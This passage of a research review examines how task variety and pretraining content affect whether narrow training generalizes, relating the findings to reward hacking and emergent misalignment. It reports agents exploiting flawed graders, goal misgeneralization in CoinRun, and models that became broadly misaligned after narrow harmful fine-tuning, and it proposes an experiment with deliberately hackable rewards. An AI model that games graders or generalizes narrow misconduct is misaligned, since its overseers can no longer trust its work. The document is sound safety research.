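Here *E*ᵢ is the sum of the squared errors that list **w**ᵢ makes on the examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise. No other method has a lower average error on the training tasks. The alternative is ridge regression, which fits a line to the examples while pulling the estimate slightly towards zero:

**ŵ** = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀ**y**.

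The rows of X are the example inputs, **y** contains their targets, and I is the identity matrix. This formula does not use the *M* training tasks, and it is the best method for tasks drawn from the full range of possibilities.

The two methods give different results on new tasks. This is easy to see when each task is defined by a single number, its slope. Suppose training included only two tasks, with slopes of 1 and −1, and σ² = 0.25. The network is then given a new task with a slope of 2. For simplicity, the examples contain no noise.

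| Examples so far | Memorizing estimate | Ridge estimate | True slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| *x* = 1, *y* = 2 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 2 |
| also *x* = 2, *y* = 4 | 1.00 | 1.90 | 2 |
| also *x* = 3, *y* = 6 | 1.00 | 1.96 | 2 |

After the first example, the slope of 1 has a squared error of 1 and the slope of −1 has a squared error of 9. The formula therefore weights the first slope about nine million (e¹⁶) times as heavily as the second. More examples increase this ratio, so the memorizing estimate stays at 1 however many there are. On a training task, however, memorizing is the better method. If the true slope is 1, a single example at *x* = 1 gives a memorizing estimate of 1.00 and a ridge estimate of 0.80.

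Raventós and colleagues compared their networks' predictions with both formulas. Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the memorizing formula and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, their predictions moved towards ridge regression, and at 32,768 tasks they matched it on new tasks, even though memorizing would still have given a lower training error.

To locate the change, the researchers increased the number of training sequences per task. The extra training moved the network towards memorizing below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, and towards ridge regression above it. The threshold roughly doubled each time the researchers doubled the length of the task lists, from about 2¹⁴ for 8 numbers to 2¹⁶ for 32. This growth is slow compared with that of the space of possible tasks, which grows exponentially with the length of the list.

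Task variety alone can therefore lead a network to learn a general method instead of memorizing answers, as the task diversity hypothesis requires. However, the method is general only within linear regression. Training also rewarded only accurate prediction, so the networks generalized a skill without having to learn one goal over another.

### Why the threshold exists

One explanation is that the network runs out of room to memorize. In support of this, a smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and Raventós and colleagues raised that threshold by making the network deeper or wider. But widening the larger transformer made no difference. The researchers also tested whether the network was memorizing the tasks imprecisely. They blurred each task in the memorizing formula by the amount that gave the best results on new tasks, and the trained network still did better.

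The results from the smaller transformer fit the suggestion that a larger network might generalize less because it can store more exceptions. A larger network may still memorize when trained on enough tasks for a small one to learn the general method.

*Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) attributes the threshold to the speed of learning. Nguyen and Reddy trained a small transformer on *K* random items, each with one of two labels. Each training sequence listed 100 items with their labels, then repeated one of the items without its label. The network could answer by remembering the item's label from training or by finding the matching item in the sequence and copying its label. Only copying works for new items. The network switched from memorizing to copying at a *K* of about 10,000.

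In their simplified model of this network, separate parts learn the two methods at the same time and add their outputs. The copying part initially learns at a rate proportional to *c*₁/*N*, where *N* is the number of labelled items in the sequence and *c*₁ is the average probability that the memorizing part assigns to the wrong label. As memorizing improves, *c*₁ shrinks and copying develops more slowly. If the network has few items to memorize, it finishes memorizing them before copying has developed, and almost no error remains to drive further learning. If it has many, copying develops first, even if the network has plenty of room to memorize them.

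Nguyen and Reddy add that the architecture determines whether speed or capacity sets the threshold. They also found that near the threshold, training runs that differed only in their random starting point ended up with one method or the other, and rarely a mixture. A single run near the threshold could therefore be misleading about whether variety leads to generalization.

Both explanations may be right about different boundaries. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from *K* Markov chains, which are random processes where the next state depends only on the current one. They describe two thresholds:

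- Below the first threshold, the network memorizes the chains. The researchers attribute this threshold to competition between learning speeds.
- Between the thresholds, the network first learns a general method and later replaces it with memorized chains.
- Above the second threshold, the network keeps the general method. The researchers suggest that it can no longer reliably store and retrieve so many chains.

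The evidence for the second threshold is less secure because it comes partly from extrapolating how long the general method lasts. But the threshold resembles the one in the regression experiments, where networks trained on too few tasks approached ridge regression and then moved away from it as training continued.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) gives an explanation closer to the argument that task diversity discourages memorizing by making it more complex. The paper treats training as a trade-off between how well a strategy fits the data and how complex it is. Memorizing fits the training tasks better but becomes more complex with each task, while the general method stays equally complex however many tasks there are. Fit counts for more as training supplies more data, so memorizing can eventually be favored over the general method.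 A formula based on this trade-off, with three free parameters, closely predicted the outputs of transformers throughout training on three kinds of problem.

The original argument was based only on the number of tasks and the resources each strategy requires, not on the length of training. If these results carry over to reward hacking, a system might learn a general way of exploiting graders early in training and later replace it with a separate trick for each environment. Researchers who tested only the final system would miss the general stage.

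### The spread of the tasks

A thousand tasks offer little variety if they are nearly identical. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) separated the number of tasks from how different they are. They also used linear regression, but each task was a direction in ten-dimensional space, or equivalently a point on a sphere. They drew the training tasks from a cap around one pole and varied the cap's half-angle, which is the angle between the pole and the cap's edge. At 180° the cap covers the whole sphere. They then tested the networks on tasks from all over the sphere, including the region opposite that pole.

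Networks trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. Networks trained on wider caps did almost equally well everywhere, including on tasks that pointed almost directly away from the cap's centre. Adding noise to the targets moved the transition to about 135°. Similar transitions appeared in a classification task and in nonlinear regression.

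The best possible estimator for the training tasks could not have generalized outside the cap. It assigns zero probability to any task there, so its estimate stays inside the cap whatever examples it is given. The networks generalized because they did not learn this estimator. The narrowly trained networks still benefited from specializing, since they beat ordinary least squares on new tasks inside the cap when they had only a few examples.

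Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 networks on between 4 and 2,048 tasks each, varying both the number of tasks and their spread. Networks trained on too few tasks only memorized them. Networks trained on many tasks from a narrow cap handled new tasks in the cap but failed outside it. Networks succeeded across the whole sphere only when the training tasks were both numerous and widely spread. Networks with two, three and ten layers all made this transition at about the same angle, so greater depth did not make up for a lack of spread.

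In ten dimensions, a cap with a half-angle of 120° covers about 94% of the sphere's surface, so the networks had to train on most of the possible directions before they generalized to the rest. The transition seems to depend on the angle rather than the fraction covered, since Goddard and colleagues found it at about the same angle in three dimensions, where the cap covers only 75% of the surface.

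The equivalent for reward hacking would be the variety of the flaws, which the cost argument also depends on. Many environments with the same flaw would resemble a narrow cap containing many tasks. Nobody can measure the distance between reward flaws the way an angle measures distance on a sphere, so the 120° figure has no direct use outside these experiments.

### Game levels and the skill of playing them

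Reinforcement learning agents also need a lot of variety before they generalize. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced Procgen, 16 simple video games in which a program generates new levels with different layouts, graphics and enemies. They trained agents from scratch on between 100 and 100,000 levels of a game and tested them on unseen levels.

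In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, agents also scored higher on the training levels once the training set was large enough. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to an implicit curriculum, in which what an agent learns on some levels helps it with others.

In another test, the researchers trained agents on levels in a fixed order, roughly as agents train on Atari games. The agents appeared to progress through the first several levels, but when the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about playing the game in general. This helps explain why the Atari agents in "Agents trained from scratch on a single task" coped so badly with small changes.

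In Procgen, performance on new levels improved fairly consistently with network size. Cobbe and colleagues multiplied the number of channels in each layer by two and by four, so the largest network had about 16 times as many parameters as the smallest. The agents trained on only 500 levels of each game, while closing the generalization gap took 10,000 levels in some games. Even so, there was no sign that extra capacity hurt generalization, as it might in regression.

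The agents generalized skills, such as avoiding obstacles or aiming at enemies. Each agent learned only one game, and the new levels had the same controls, rules and reward as the old ones. The results therefore show that training on varied levels helps an agent play unfamiliar ones, but they do not show what goal the agent pursues there.

### CoinRun and the position of the coin

In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the agent starts at the left of each level and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels that always had the coin at the far right, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization,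 meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple program that chose randomly among three rightward moves collected it in 55.50%. The agent therefore got most of its coins by running into them as it moved right. The paper promotes a proprietary method from the company Aligned AI, which looks better when the standard agent does poorly, but the finding agrees with that of Langosco and colleagues.

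The 100,000 levels varied in almost everything, but the coin was always at the end, so training didn't distinguish getting the coin from reaching the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents were much more likely to go for it, and more randomization helped further. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese, they varied its position within a region in the top right corner. Agents kept heading for the corner until that region was quite large. As in the regression experiments, the variety of the training examples mattered as well as their number, and the examples had to vary in the right feature.

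In a third game, the wrong goal was collecting objects rather than reaching a location. The agent collects keys to open chests, and it earns a reward only for opening chests. Langosco and colleagues trained it on levels with twice as many chests as keys, where more keys always meant more reward, then tested it on levels with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the on-screen inventory.

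These agents had no pretraining, so a network can carry a mistaken goal into new levels without first being trained on text. But goal misgeneralization differs from reward hacking, because the reward in these games was correct and the agents scored badly on it in the test levels.

More varied training could therefore reduce goal misgeneralization but make reward hacking worse. When some coins were placed at random, the agents learned to follow the reward as written instead of a feature that happened to accompany it. The designer wants this if the reward is sound. But when every environment's reward has the same flaw, varying everything else would teach the agent to follow the flawed reward more reliably. Variety would discourage hacking only if some environments penalized the exploit or rewarded the intended behaviour more highly.

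### XLand and the Adaptive Agent

In the largest experiment in this area, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team gave an agent billions of tasks (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, 2023). They used an extended version of XLand, a simulated 3D world in which a program generates the terrain, objects, goals and rules for how objects interact. A goal might be to hold a certain object, and a rule might turn a yellow sphere and a black cube into a purple cube when they come close. Some rules are hidden from the agent, so it must experiment to find them. The system can generate more than 10⁴⁰ tasks.

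The agent, AdA, attempts each task several times. At test time its weights stay fixed between attempts, but it remembers the earlier ones. Its score improved with further attempts on more than 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players did. In one of these, it tried different combinations of objects until it found one that worked, then repeated the solution more efficiently. It failed some tasks that people could solve, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, a situation that was rare in training.

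The team compared training on 200 million tasks with training on 25 billion. Agents of the same size scored higher on new tasks after training on the larger pool, and the larger of two networks benefited more. The team suggest that large models are especially prone to overfit a small pool. In a separate comparison, they varied the size of the network's main component from 6 million to 265 million parameters. Larger networks did better, particularly with more attempts and on the tasks with the lowest scores. The team used a single random seed for each comparison, which they justify by the low variation they saw between seeds.

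AdA came closer to general problem solving than the other agents in this section, and like them, it generalized a skill, in this case finding out by experiment how an unfamiliar world works. It received an encoded description of the goal in every task, so we can infer little from the results about which goal it would pursue without one. AdA earned a reward exactly when it met the stated goal, so the observed and hidden rewards were identical and there was no flaw in the reward to exploit. Still, a system that experiments to discover hidden rules has much of the ability it would need to discover what a faulty grader checks.

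More recent work on robot control supports the link between network size and the number of tasks. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) trained agents on 10 or 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as closing a door or pressing a button on a coffee machine. Simple networks matched or beat specialized designs with the same number of parameters. Large networks showed signs of losing their ability to keep learning when trained on few tasks, but not when trained on more.

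The gains from size came mainly from the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward. Shrinking the part that chooses actions had little effect, but shrinking the critic substantially reduced performance. Total parameter count can therefore be a poor guide to what a larger agent does better. McLean and colleagues gave the agent a label identifying each task and measured success on the benchmark's own tasks. They studied how well one network can learn many skills at once and did not test whether a skill or a goal transfers to a new task.

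### The missing reward-hacking test

Testing whether task variety alone produces general reward hacking would require many training tasks with exploitable rewards, and new tasks on which to look for hacking. An environment like XLand could supply both. Suppose the agent is told to "put the yellow sphere next to the black cube", but the reward program checks only colours, so the agent can use any yellow object. In another task, the program might measure distance through a wall, or keep giving reward after the agent has taken the sphere away. The agent would train on many such tasks and, like AdA, learn from the reward it received on each attempt.

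As with a comparison of network sizes, the test would also need a control group that trains on the same tasks with sound rewards. Both groups would then attempt three kinds of held-out task:

- **New worlds with a familiar flaw.** More exploitation than in the control group would show exploit transfer.
- **New worlds with an unfamiliar kind of flaw.** More exploitation here would show general reward hacking.
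- **New worlds with sound rewards.** These would measure ordinary skill, and also whether agents trained on flawed rewards waste attempts looking for exploits that do not exist.

The main result would be the difference between the groups on unfamiliar flaws,

Δ(*n*) = *h*_flawed(*n*) − *h*_sound(*n*),

where *h* is the proportion of those tasks in which the agent uses the exploit and *n* is the number of training tasks. To take invented figures, suppose that with 10 training tasks the rates are 22% and 20%, and with 10,000 they are 70% and 30%. Δ then rises from 2 to 40 percentage points. The rise from 20% to 30% in the control group reflects greater skill at finding what pays, and subtracting it leaves the effect of having trained on flawed rewards. If Δ stayed near zero while ordinary skill improved, variety alone would not be enough.

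The regression and CoinRun experiments suggest that researchers would need to vary the number of tasks and the range of flaws separately. They would also need to do several runs at each setting, because runs near a threshold can end with different strategies, and test the agents throughout training, in case a general strategy appears and then fades. Repeating the test with networks of different sizes would show whether larger ones need more variety before they generalize.

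Emergent misalignment would be harder to test, because these agents don't use language and so can't give harmful advice. XLand's multiplayer tasks could provide a rough substitute. Researchers could check whether agents trained on flawed rewards in solo tasks are more likely than the control group to take an object that another player needs, when doing so brings them no reward. A clear difference would be difficult to explain by pretraining, since these agents would never have been trained on text about cheating.

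## Experiments that change what a model is pretrained on

Researchers can also study pretraining by changing its content while keeping the network and its later training the same. Few have done so, because pretraining is the most expensive stage. Most of these studies save money by using a small network and an artificial language, or by adding documents near the end of pretraining.

### An artificial language with two answers to every question

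Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, invented a language to control everything the network learned from. Its basic units are "steps", which play the role of ideas. Each step has its own small grammar that produces strings of two to five tokens, so the same step can appear in several wordings. The network receives only the tokens and has to learn which strings belong to the same step.

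A domain represents a subject, such as medicine, and consists of 16 steps and the probabilities of moving from one to another. A task represents a kind of request, such as summarizing, and consists of a rule for choosing the answer. Each prompt begins with a task label, followed by a random walk through three to six of the domain's steps. The answer is one or more steps from the walk, reworded.

Every task has two valid answers, variant 1 and variant 2. In one task, variant 1 is the last step of the walk and variant 2 is the first. Askin and colleagues call variant 1 "aligned" and variant 2 "misaligned", but neither is more correct or more harmful than the other.

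The simpler of their two settings has five domains and six tasks, which makes 30 combinations, or cells. Training had three stages:

1. **Pretraining.** A GPT-2-small network, a design with roughly 100 million parameters, started from random weights and learned to predict text from all 30 cells. The answers were variant 1 in 40% of examples and variant 2 in the rest.
2. **Alignment.** The researchers fine-tuned the network on 120,000 examples from all 30 cells, always with variant 1 as the answer.
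3. **Narrow retraining.** They then fine-tuned it on variant 2 in a single cell, for only 10 updates of 16 examples each.

To measure the spread of this last change, they tested the network in every cell and calculated

Δ*v*₂ = (variant-2 rate after narrow retraining) − (variant-2 rate of the aligned network).

An answer that matches neither variant counts as incoherent, so general damage to the network does not raise the score.

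One of the cells they retrained combines the first domain with a task about repetition. In the walk A, B, A, C, variant 1 is the first step that occurs only once (B), and variant 2 is the first that occurs more than once (A). Before retraining, the network almost never gave variant 2 on this task. Afterwards it gave variant 2 between 84% and 93% of the time in all five domains, including one with almost nothing in common with the training domain. The table shows how much the change spread to other tasks, as a range across the five domains.

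| Task | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Δ*v*₂ (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique or repeated (retrained in one domain) | First step that occurs once | First step that occurs more than once | 84 to 93 |
| Most or least frequent | Most frequent step | Least frequent step | 59 to 78 |
| First or last | Last step | First step | 28 to 39 |
| Second or penultimate | Second step, then the last | Penultimate step, then the first | 11 to 21 |
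| Extremes or middle | First and last steps | Middle step | 11 to 21 |
| Majority or minority | Step that fills over half the walk | First other step | About 0 |

Askin and colleagues attribute the larger effects to the tasks' shared reliance on counting or position. The first-or-last task suggests that something else is involved too. When no step repeats, the answer to the retrained task is the first step of the walk under variant 1 and the last step under variant 2. On those walks, retraining taught the network to answer with the last step instead of the first. Its answers on the first-or-last task moved the opposite way, which a simple habit of choosing the last step would not produce.

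Retraining may instead have partly undone the alignment stage, which had moved all the tasks to variant 1 together. As evidence, the researchers found a single direction in the network's internal activity that separated the aligned and retrained versions. Shifting the aligned network's activity along this direction reduced variant-1 answers across all 30 cells from 96% to 23%. If alignment created this link between tasks, the spread depends on more than pretraining. Retraining a network that had skipped the alignment stage would help settle this.

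### Similar tasks and well-learned tasks

In the second setting, Askin and colleagues could vary task similarity and domain similarity separately. They divided a pool of 64 steps into two equal sets and defined a task in which variant 1 is the first step in the walk that belongs to set 1, and variant 2 is the first that belongs to set 2. Three related tasks used the same rule but divided the pool differently, keeping 28, 24 or 16 of the original 32 steps in set 1. Two random divisions would share 16 on average, so the last task's division is unrelated to the original.

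The researchers retrained the network on the original task in one domain. The resulting change spread more to similar tasks and domains than to dissimilar ones, but task similarity mattered more than domain similarity. Much of the effect remained when the domain changed and the task stayed the same, but it dropped sharply when the task changed, even in a similar domain.

In another experiment in this setting, the researchers excluded two domains from all three training stages. After they retrained the network on the first-or-last task in a familiar domain, it gave variant-2 answers to that task 21 to 37 points more often in the two excluded domains.

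They found the same pattern after fine-tuning pretrained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on harmful answers in English. For example, a model trained on harmful medical tutoring tended to give more harmful answers when tutoring other subjects than when responding to other kinds of medical request. If reward hacking spreads in the same way, a model that learned to cheat when summarizing medical notes would be more likely to cheat when summarizing sports reports than when giving medical advice.

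How well the network had learned a task also mattered. In the simpler setting, the more accurate the aligned network was on a task, the further the effect of retraining on it in one domain spread to the same task in other domains. This relationship weakened but did not disappear when the researchers allowed for how strongly retraining had affected the training cell itself. They suggest that the network handles a well-learned task with the same computations in every domain, so a change made in one domain affects them all. The comparison covers only six tasks, and the aligned network seems to have scored at least 88% on each, so it could do even the "hard" ones.

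### Changing the share of one variant in pretraining

Askin and colleagues also pretrained four networks that differed only in how often variant 2 was the answer: 32.5%, 55%, 77.5% or 100% of the time. All four then went through the same alignment stage. Next, they retrained one copy of each network on the easiest task in one domain and another copy on the hardest, which is to give every step in the walk that belongs to a given set. They averaged the variant-2 rate over all the other cells that had appeared in pretraining.

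For the easiest task, this average stayed between 15% and 18% whatever the pretraining mix. For the hardest task, it rose from about 7% in the network with the least variant 2 to about 15% in the network with the most. Those averages are 20% and 37% of the rate in the retrained cell, which therefore rose only from about 35% to 41%, so stronger local retraining cannot explain most of the increase.

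These averages are variant-2 rates without the aligned network's own rate subtracted. A network that saw more of variant 2 in pretraining might still give it more often after alignment, which would raise its average even if retraining spread no further. The easiest task provides a partial check, because the easy-task and hard-task copies came from the same aligned network. A higher starting rate should have raised both averages, but the easy-task average stayed flat. The hard-task result therefore probably reflects wider spread, though it comes from one network at each setting.

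These experiments show that a narrow change can spread without a large network or natural-language text. This counts against the strongest form of the size hypothesis, that small models show little spread. The experiments do not separate the effect of pretraining from that of task diversity, because pretraining covered every task in the grid, and even the network with the least variant 2 in its pretraining was trained on plenty of it. A better test would hold the amount of pretraining constant while varying the number of tasks, and would leave variant 2 out of pretraining for some of those tasks. If retraining could still produce variant 2 on them, the behaviour would not need to appear in pretraining in order to spread.

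The experiments also differ from reward hacking. The network learned to imitate given answers and was never trained on a reward, so it had no reward to exploit. A "misaligned" answer here only means choosing the first step instead of the last. The result models how a narrow change spreads, but it cannot show why a language model trained on insecure code would start praising tyranny.

### Pretraining on text about AI

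In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that reads about badly behaved AI systems learns to behave like them. They used ordinary text and studied behaviour that does have a harmful meaning. They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 550 billion tokens, mostly web text. A full training run cost about $35,000.

The researchers trained the baseline model on an unfiltered corpus. For a second model, they removed documents that mentioned AI or portrayed intelligent non-human beings negatively, about 9% of the text, and replaced them with other documents from the corpus. They trained the other two models on the unfiltered corpus plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the training text. One model's invented documents described AI systems that misbehaved when the stakes were high, and the other's described systems that behaved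 well. The invented documents included news articles, research papers and film plots.

The test had 4,174 questions, each offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, a model is designing its successor and must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The researchers based 2,671 of the questions on articles and podcasts about AI safety, and wrote the invented documents around the same scenarios. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any training as an assistant.

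| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned-AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45% to 9% is large, and the similar fall on the textbook questions shows that the model had learned more than the answers to particular scenarios. The evidence that stories about bad AI cause harm is weaker. Guessing between two options would score 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% may reflect near-random choice more than a tendency to misbehave. The misaligned documents moved the score to about chance on one set of questions and left it unchanged on the other.

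Tice and colleagues then trained all four models as assistants, first by fine-tuning them on about 2 million conversations and then by training them on pairs of better and worse answers. On the article-based questions, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given aligned-AI documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model given misaligned-AI documents also did better than the unfiltered model, although it had done worse before assistant training. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away when the pretraining data contains more of it.

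Assistant training removed most of the differences between the four models on tests of personality traits such as narcissism. The differences in misalignment lasted longer. Misalignment rates hardly changed when the researchers trained the assistants on another 728 million tokens of programming and multiple-choice questions.

Misalignment rates after assistant training were similar whether aligned-AI documents were added late in pretraining or throughout it. The rate was 15.2% when 500 million tokens of these documents were added in the last 1% of pretraining, and 13.2% when about ten times as many were added throughout. The researchers had only one training run for each condition, so they could not measure how much these rates vary by chance.

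### A better starting point did not limit the spread

These results show how a model behaves before anyone trains it on something narrowly bad, not how far the effects of that training spread. Suppose fine-tuning on bad advice raises one model's rate of misbehavior on test questions from 30% to 60%, and another's from 5% to 35%. The second model is safer both before and after, but the fine-tuning spread equally far in both, by 30 percentage points. To explain why reward hacking generalizes, we need to explain the increase, and we can infer little about it from a low starting rate.

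In an appendix, Tice and colleagues also tested whether narrow fine-tuning made their models broadly misaligned. They fine-tuned each of the four assistants separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, then asked the open-ended questions that Betley and colleagues had used to test models trained on insecure code. All four models became misaligned after each kind of training. For example, after training on financial advice, the model pretrained with aligned-AI documents recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. No pretraining condition was consistently better than the others.

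The aligned-AI documents therefore improved the model's starting disposition but did not clearly protect it against later bad training. The filtered model's result is more informative about the pretraining hypothesis, because that model had seen very little about AI systems, good or bad, and still became broadly misaligned. This suggests that emergent misalignment probably does not require stories about rogue AI.

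The filter left in text about human liars, criminals and tyrants, so a broader version of the hypothesis could still be true. Testing it would require removing descriptions of human wrongdoing from the corpus, which would be far harder than removing text about AI and might leave a model that understood little about people. It is easier to study what a model has already learned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a pretrained model's internal activity could predict its alignment scores after narrow fine-tuning. The section "What pretrained representations predict about the spread of misalignment" examines this kind of evidence.

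### Documents that explain later training

The aligned-AI documents had no direct connection with the bad advice that came later. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) wrote documents that did have one. They used midtraining, a late stage of pretraining on selected text, which let them start from a finished base model. The model was Nemotron 3 Super, an NVIDIA mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion total parameters.

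The documents said that AI systems may behave badly in a "quarantine" context, so that researchers can study the results, and that they behave normally elsewhere. The context was named by a token the researchers had added to the model's vocabulary. The researchers trained the model on 300 million tokens of these documents and 300 million tokens of ordinary pretraining text, then trained it to hold conversations. Next, they fine-tuned it on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, with instructions placing the model in the quarantine context. They then tested it without those instructions.

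A control model was fine-tuned with the same instructions but had never been trained on the documents. It gave harmful advice on 49% of new questions like those in the fine-tuning data, and its average misalignment on six broader tests was 41%. For the model trained on documents covering several kinds of bad behaviour, the figures were 21% and 17%. Documents about rogue or misused AI also reduced misalignment, although they did not focus on risky advice.

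Unlike the stories of well-behaved AI, these documents seem to have changed when the model applied what it had learned. When the harmful advice in the data was in German or Shakespearean English, the model still generalized that style to other conversations. It had also learned the bad behaviour, since instructions resembling the ones used in training brought some of it back even without the special token.

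This is direct evidence that training on text before fine-tuning can affect how far narrow misconduct spreads, but the effect did not carry over consistently to models with 30 and 550 billion parameters from the same family. Openly asking for harmful advice during fine-tuning, instead of adding documents, worked better on questions similar to the training data and about as well on the broader tests. The base model had also finished its main pretraining before it was trained on the documents, so the experiment shows that added knowledge can limit the spread, but not that pretraining makes the spread possible.

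Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how easily later training overrides this kind of influence. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. A clerk can follow a charter that shares out the work fairly, or choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained one copy of a model on documents about clerks who follow the charter, and another on documents about clerks who minimize cost. They then fine-tuned both copies on 8,192 assignments in which the two motives led to the same choice.

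This resembles CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level, because the training examples cannot show which goal the designer intends. Here, the earlier documents determined which goal each copy learned. When the motives later conflicted, the charter-trained copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a mixture-of-experts model with about 110 billion total parameters, followed the charter 90% of the time, while the other copy chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

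The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with assignments that favoured the opposite motive. Charter-following in the first copy fell from 90% to 13%, and cost-minimizing in the second fell from 92% to 46%. The first copy, which had been trained on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, still endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. Randomizing the coin's position in 2% of CoinRun levels also had a large effect. Pretraining may therefore determine how a model generalizes from ambiguous examples but have much less influence once a few examples resolve the ambiguity.

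Flawed rewards can be ambiguous in this sense. If a programming exercise has no exploitable bug, a strategy of solving the problem honestly and a strategy of satisfying the grader lead to the same submission. A bug makes the submissions differ, and reinforcement learning then strengthens whichever strategy scores higher. Baines and colleagues' results suggest that a small number of exercises with bugs could outweigh a favourable disposition from pretraining, though they tested neither reward hacking nor emergent misalignment.

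Baines and colleagues tried reinforcement learning in the trading world, using a Gemma model with 26 billion total parameters, about 4 billion of them active. After supervised fine-tuning on the ambiguous assignments, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points over a control. After reinforcement learning on the same kind of task, without written reasoning, the increase was only 8 points. They cite work from Anthropic in which such effects persisted through reinforcement learning, and work from OpenAI in which they tended to disappear during training for reasoning. Some experiments in "Reinforcement learning of language models in hackable environments" combine reinforcement learning with synthetic document fine-tuning.

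## What pretrained representations predict about the spread of misalignment

Because changing the pretraining corpus is expensive, many researchers have studied finished models instead. They record a model's internal activity, fine-tune the model on something narrowly harmful, and check whether the recordings predict where harmful answers appear. If they do, the way the model already represents prompts helps determine how far the effects of narrow fine-tuning spread. Most of this work uses supervised fine-tuning and measures emergent misalignment, so it bears only indirectly on general reward hacking.

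### How training on one prompt changes the answers to others

A language model turns each token of a prompt into a long list of numbers, and each layer of the network adds to that list. The list at a chosen layer and token is called an activation. Researchers often read it at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer. They measure the distance between two activations **a** and **b** by the angle between them:

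distance = 1 − (**a**·**b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|).

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose each activation **a** had two numbers instead of thousands, and the harmfulness of an answer depended on a score **w**·**a**, where **w** is a pair of adjustable weights. Training the model to give a harmful answer to a medical question raises the score for that question. The most direct way to raise it is to move **w** in the direction of the question's activation. If that activation is (1, 0) and the step size is 0.5, **w** changes by (0.5, 0). The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so other scores change too.

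| Prompt | Activation | Distance from the medical question | Change in harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question (used in training) | (1, 0) | 0 | +0.5 |
| Question about dieting | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.2 | +0.4 |
| Request for a translation | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a general version of this calculation. One small update on a prompt *x* with answer *y* changes the log-probabilities of the answers to another prompt *x*′ by approximately

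−η A(*x*′) K(*x*′, *x*) G(*x*, *y*).

Here η is the step size, G is the error on the training example, and A converts the result into log-probabilities. K, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how similarly the network's weights affect its outputs for the two prompts. In the single-layer example above, K is the product **a**·**b**. In a deep network, K depends on every layer, so the distance between activations at one layer is only a rough substitute for it.

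*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that K's overall pattern barely changed while language models were fine-tuned. Its cosine similarity to the starting pattern could exceed 0.99. Similarities between prompts measured before fine-tuning should therefore be a reasonable guide to the effects of fine-tuning, even though K can change during training.

### Distance from the training data

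Li and colleagues tested this in 12 combinations of model and dataset, drawn from six models with 14 to 32 billion parameters and four sets of harmful examples: insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. For each combination, they averaged the activations of the training prompts to find the centre of the dataset. They then used the model from before the narrow training to measure how far 822 ordinary user prompts lay from that centre.

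Another language model scored the fine-tuned models' answers to the 822 prompts for harm from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance from the training data, grouped them in batches of up to 20 and compared each batch's average distance with its average harm score. Prompts closer to the training data tended to draw more harmful answers in all 12 combinations. The average rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harm fell with every increase in distance, and the average Pearson correlation was −0.72. For the same models without the narrow training, the figures were −0.07 and −0.10.

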